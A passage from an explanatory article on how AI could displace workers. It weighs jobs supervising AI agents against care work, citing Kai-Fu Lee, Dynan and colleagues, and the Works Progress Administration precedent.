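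Employment statistics do not show whether such jobs are growing, because the official American classification has no occupation for people who direct AI agents. Advertisements for senior jobs on Indeed rose over the year to May 2026, and PwC found growth in entry-level roles exposed to AI that had begun to require skills such as leadership, but this indirect evidence is weak because neither source measures how many people supervise agents. At OpenAI, researchers direct agents as part of jobs they already had. If other companies do the same, directing agents will become a common task but not a large occupation.

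Supervisors also need enough experience to recognise mistakes, and people often gain that experience in the junior jobs that employers are now cutting. Dynan and colleagues point out that a company has too little reason to train beginners, because they may later leave for a competitor. They suggest that if AI takes over the work that makes beginners useful, governments might encourage employers to coordinate how many junior positions they offer, or subsidise that coordination.

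### Care and teaching as the alternative

In 2018 Lee expected most of the new work to come from jobs involving "empathy and human touch", which he told WBUR would become the largest group. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that such work could make up for the lost jobs for at least a couple of decades, and perhaps permanently. For example, he told IEEE Spectrum that once AI makes the diagnosis, caregivers with four years of education could do much of a doctor's work, so care would become cheaper and patients would get more time with a person.

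He still recommended such work at Peking University in August 2026. But his first piece of advice there, according to Beijing Daily, was to become someone others can hold accountable and therefore trust to manage AI.

Care is the more realistic option for large numbers of displaced workers. One person can direct more agents as the agents improve, but a nurse can't comfort dozens of patients in the same hour. Dynan and colleagues consider personal care the most promising kind of public job, because some of it requires little training or equipment and many older people will need care they can't afford. Public employment on this scale has a precedent in the Works Progress Administration. They note that it employed about 3 million people in the 1930s out of a labour force of about 50 million, equivalent to about 10 million today.

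Even so, American healthcare and social assistance employ only about 24 million people. Adding 11 million workers would increase that workforce by almost half, and adding 36 million would make it two and a half times as large. Lee also warned in his 2018 essay that workers in safe but poorly paid jobs, such as home care, would compete with "a vast pool of desperate fellow workers". Without public money, many people who need care could not pay for it, and care workers' wages could fall. His plan for care jobs therefore depends on the same taxes as his plan for payments.
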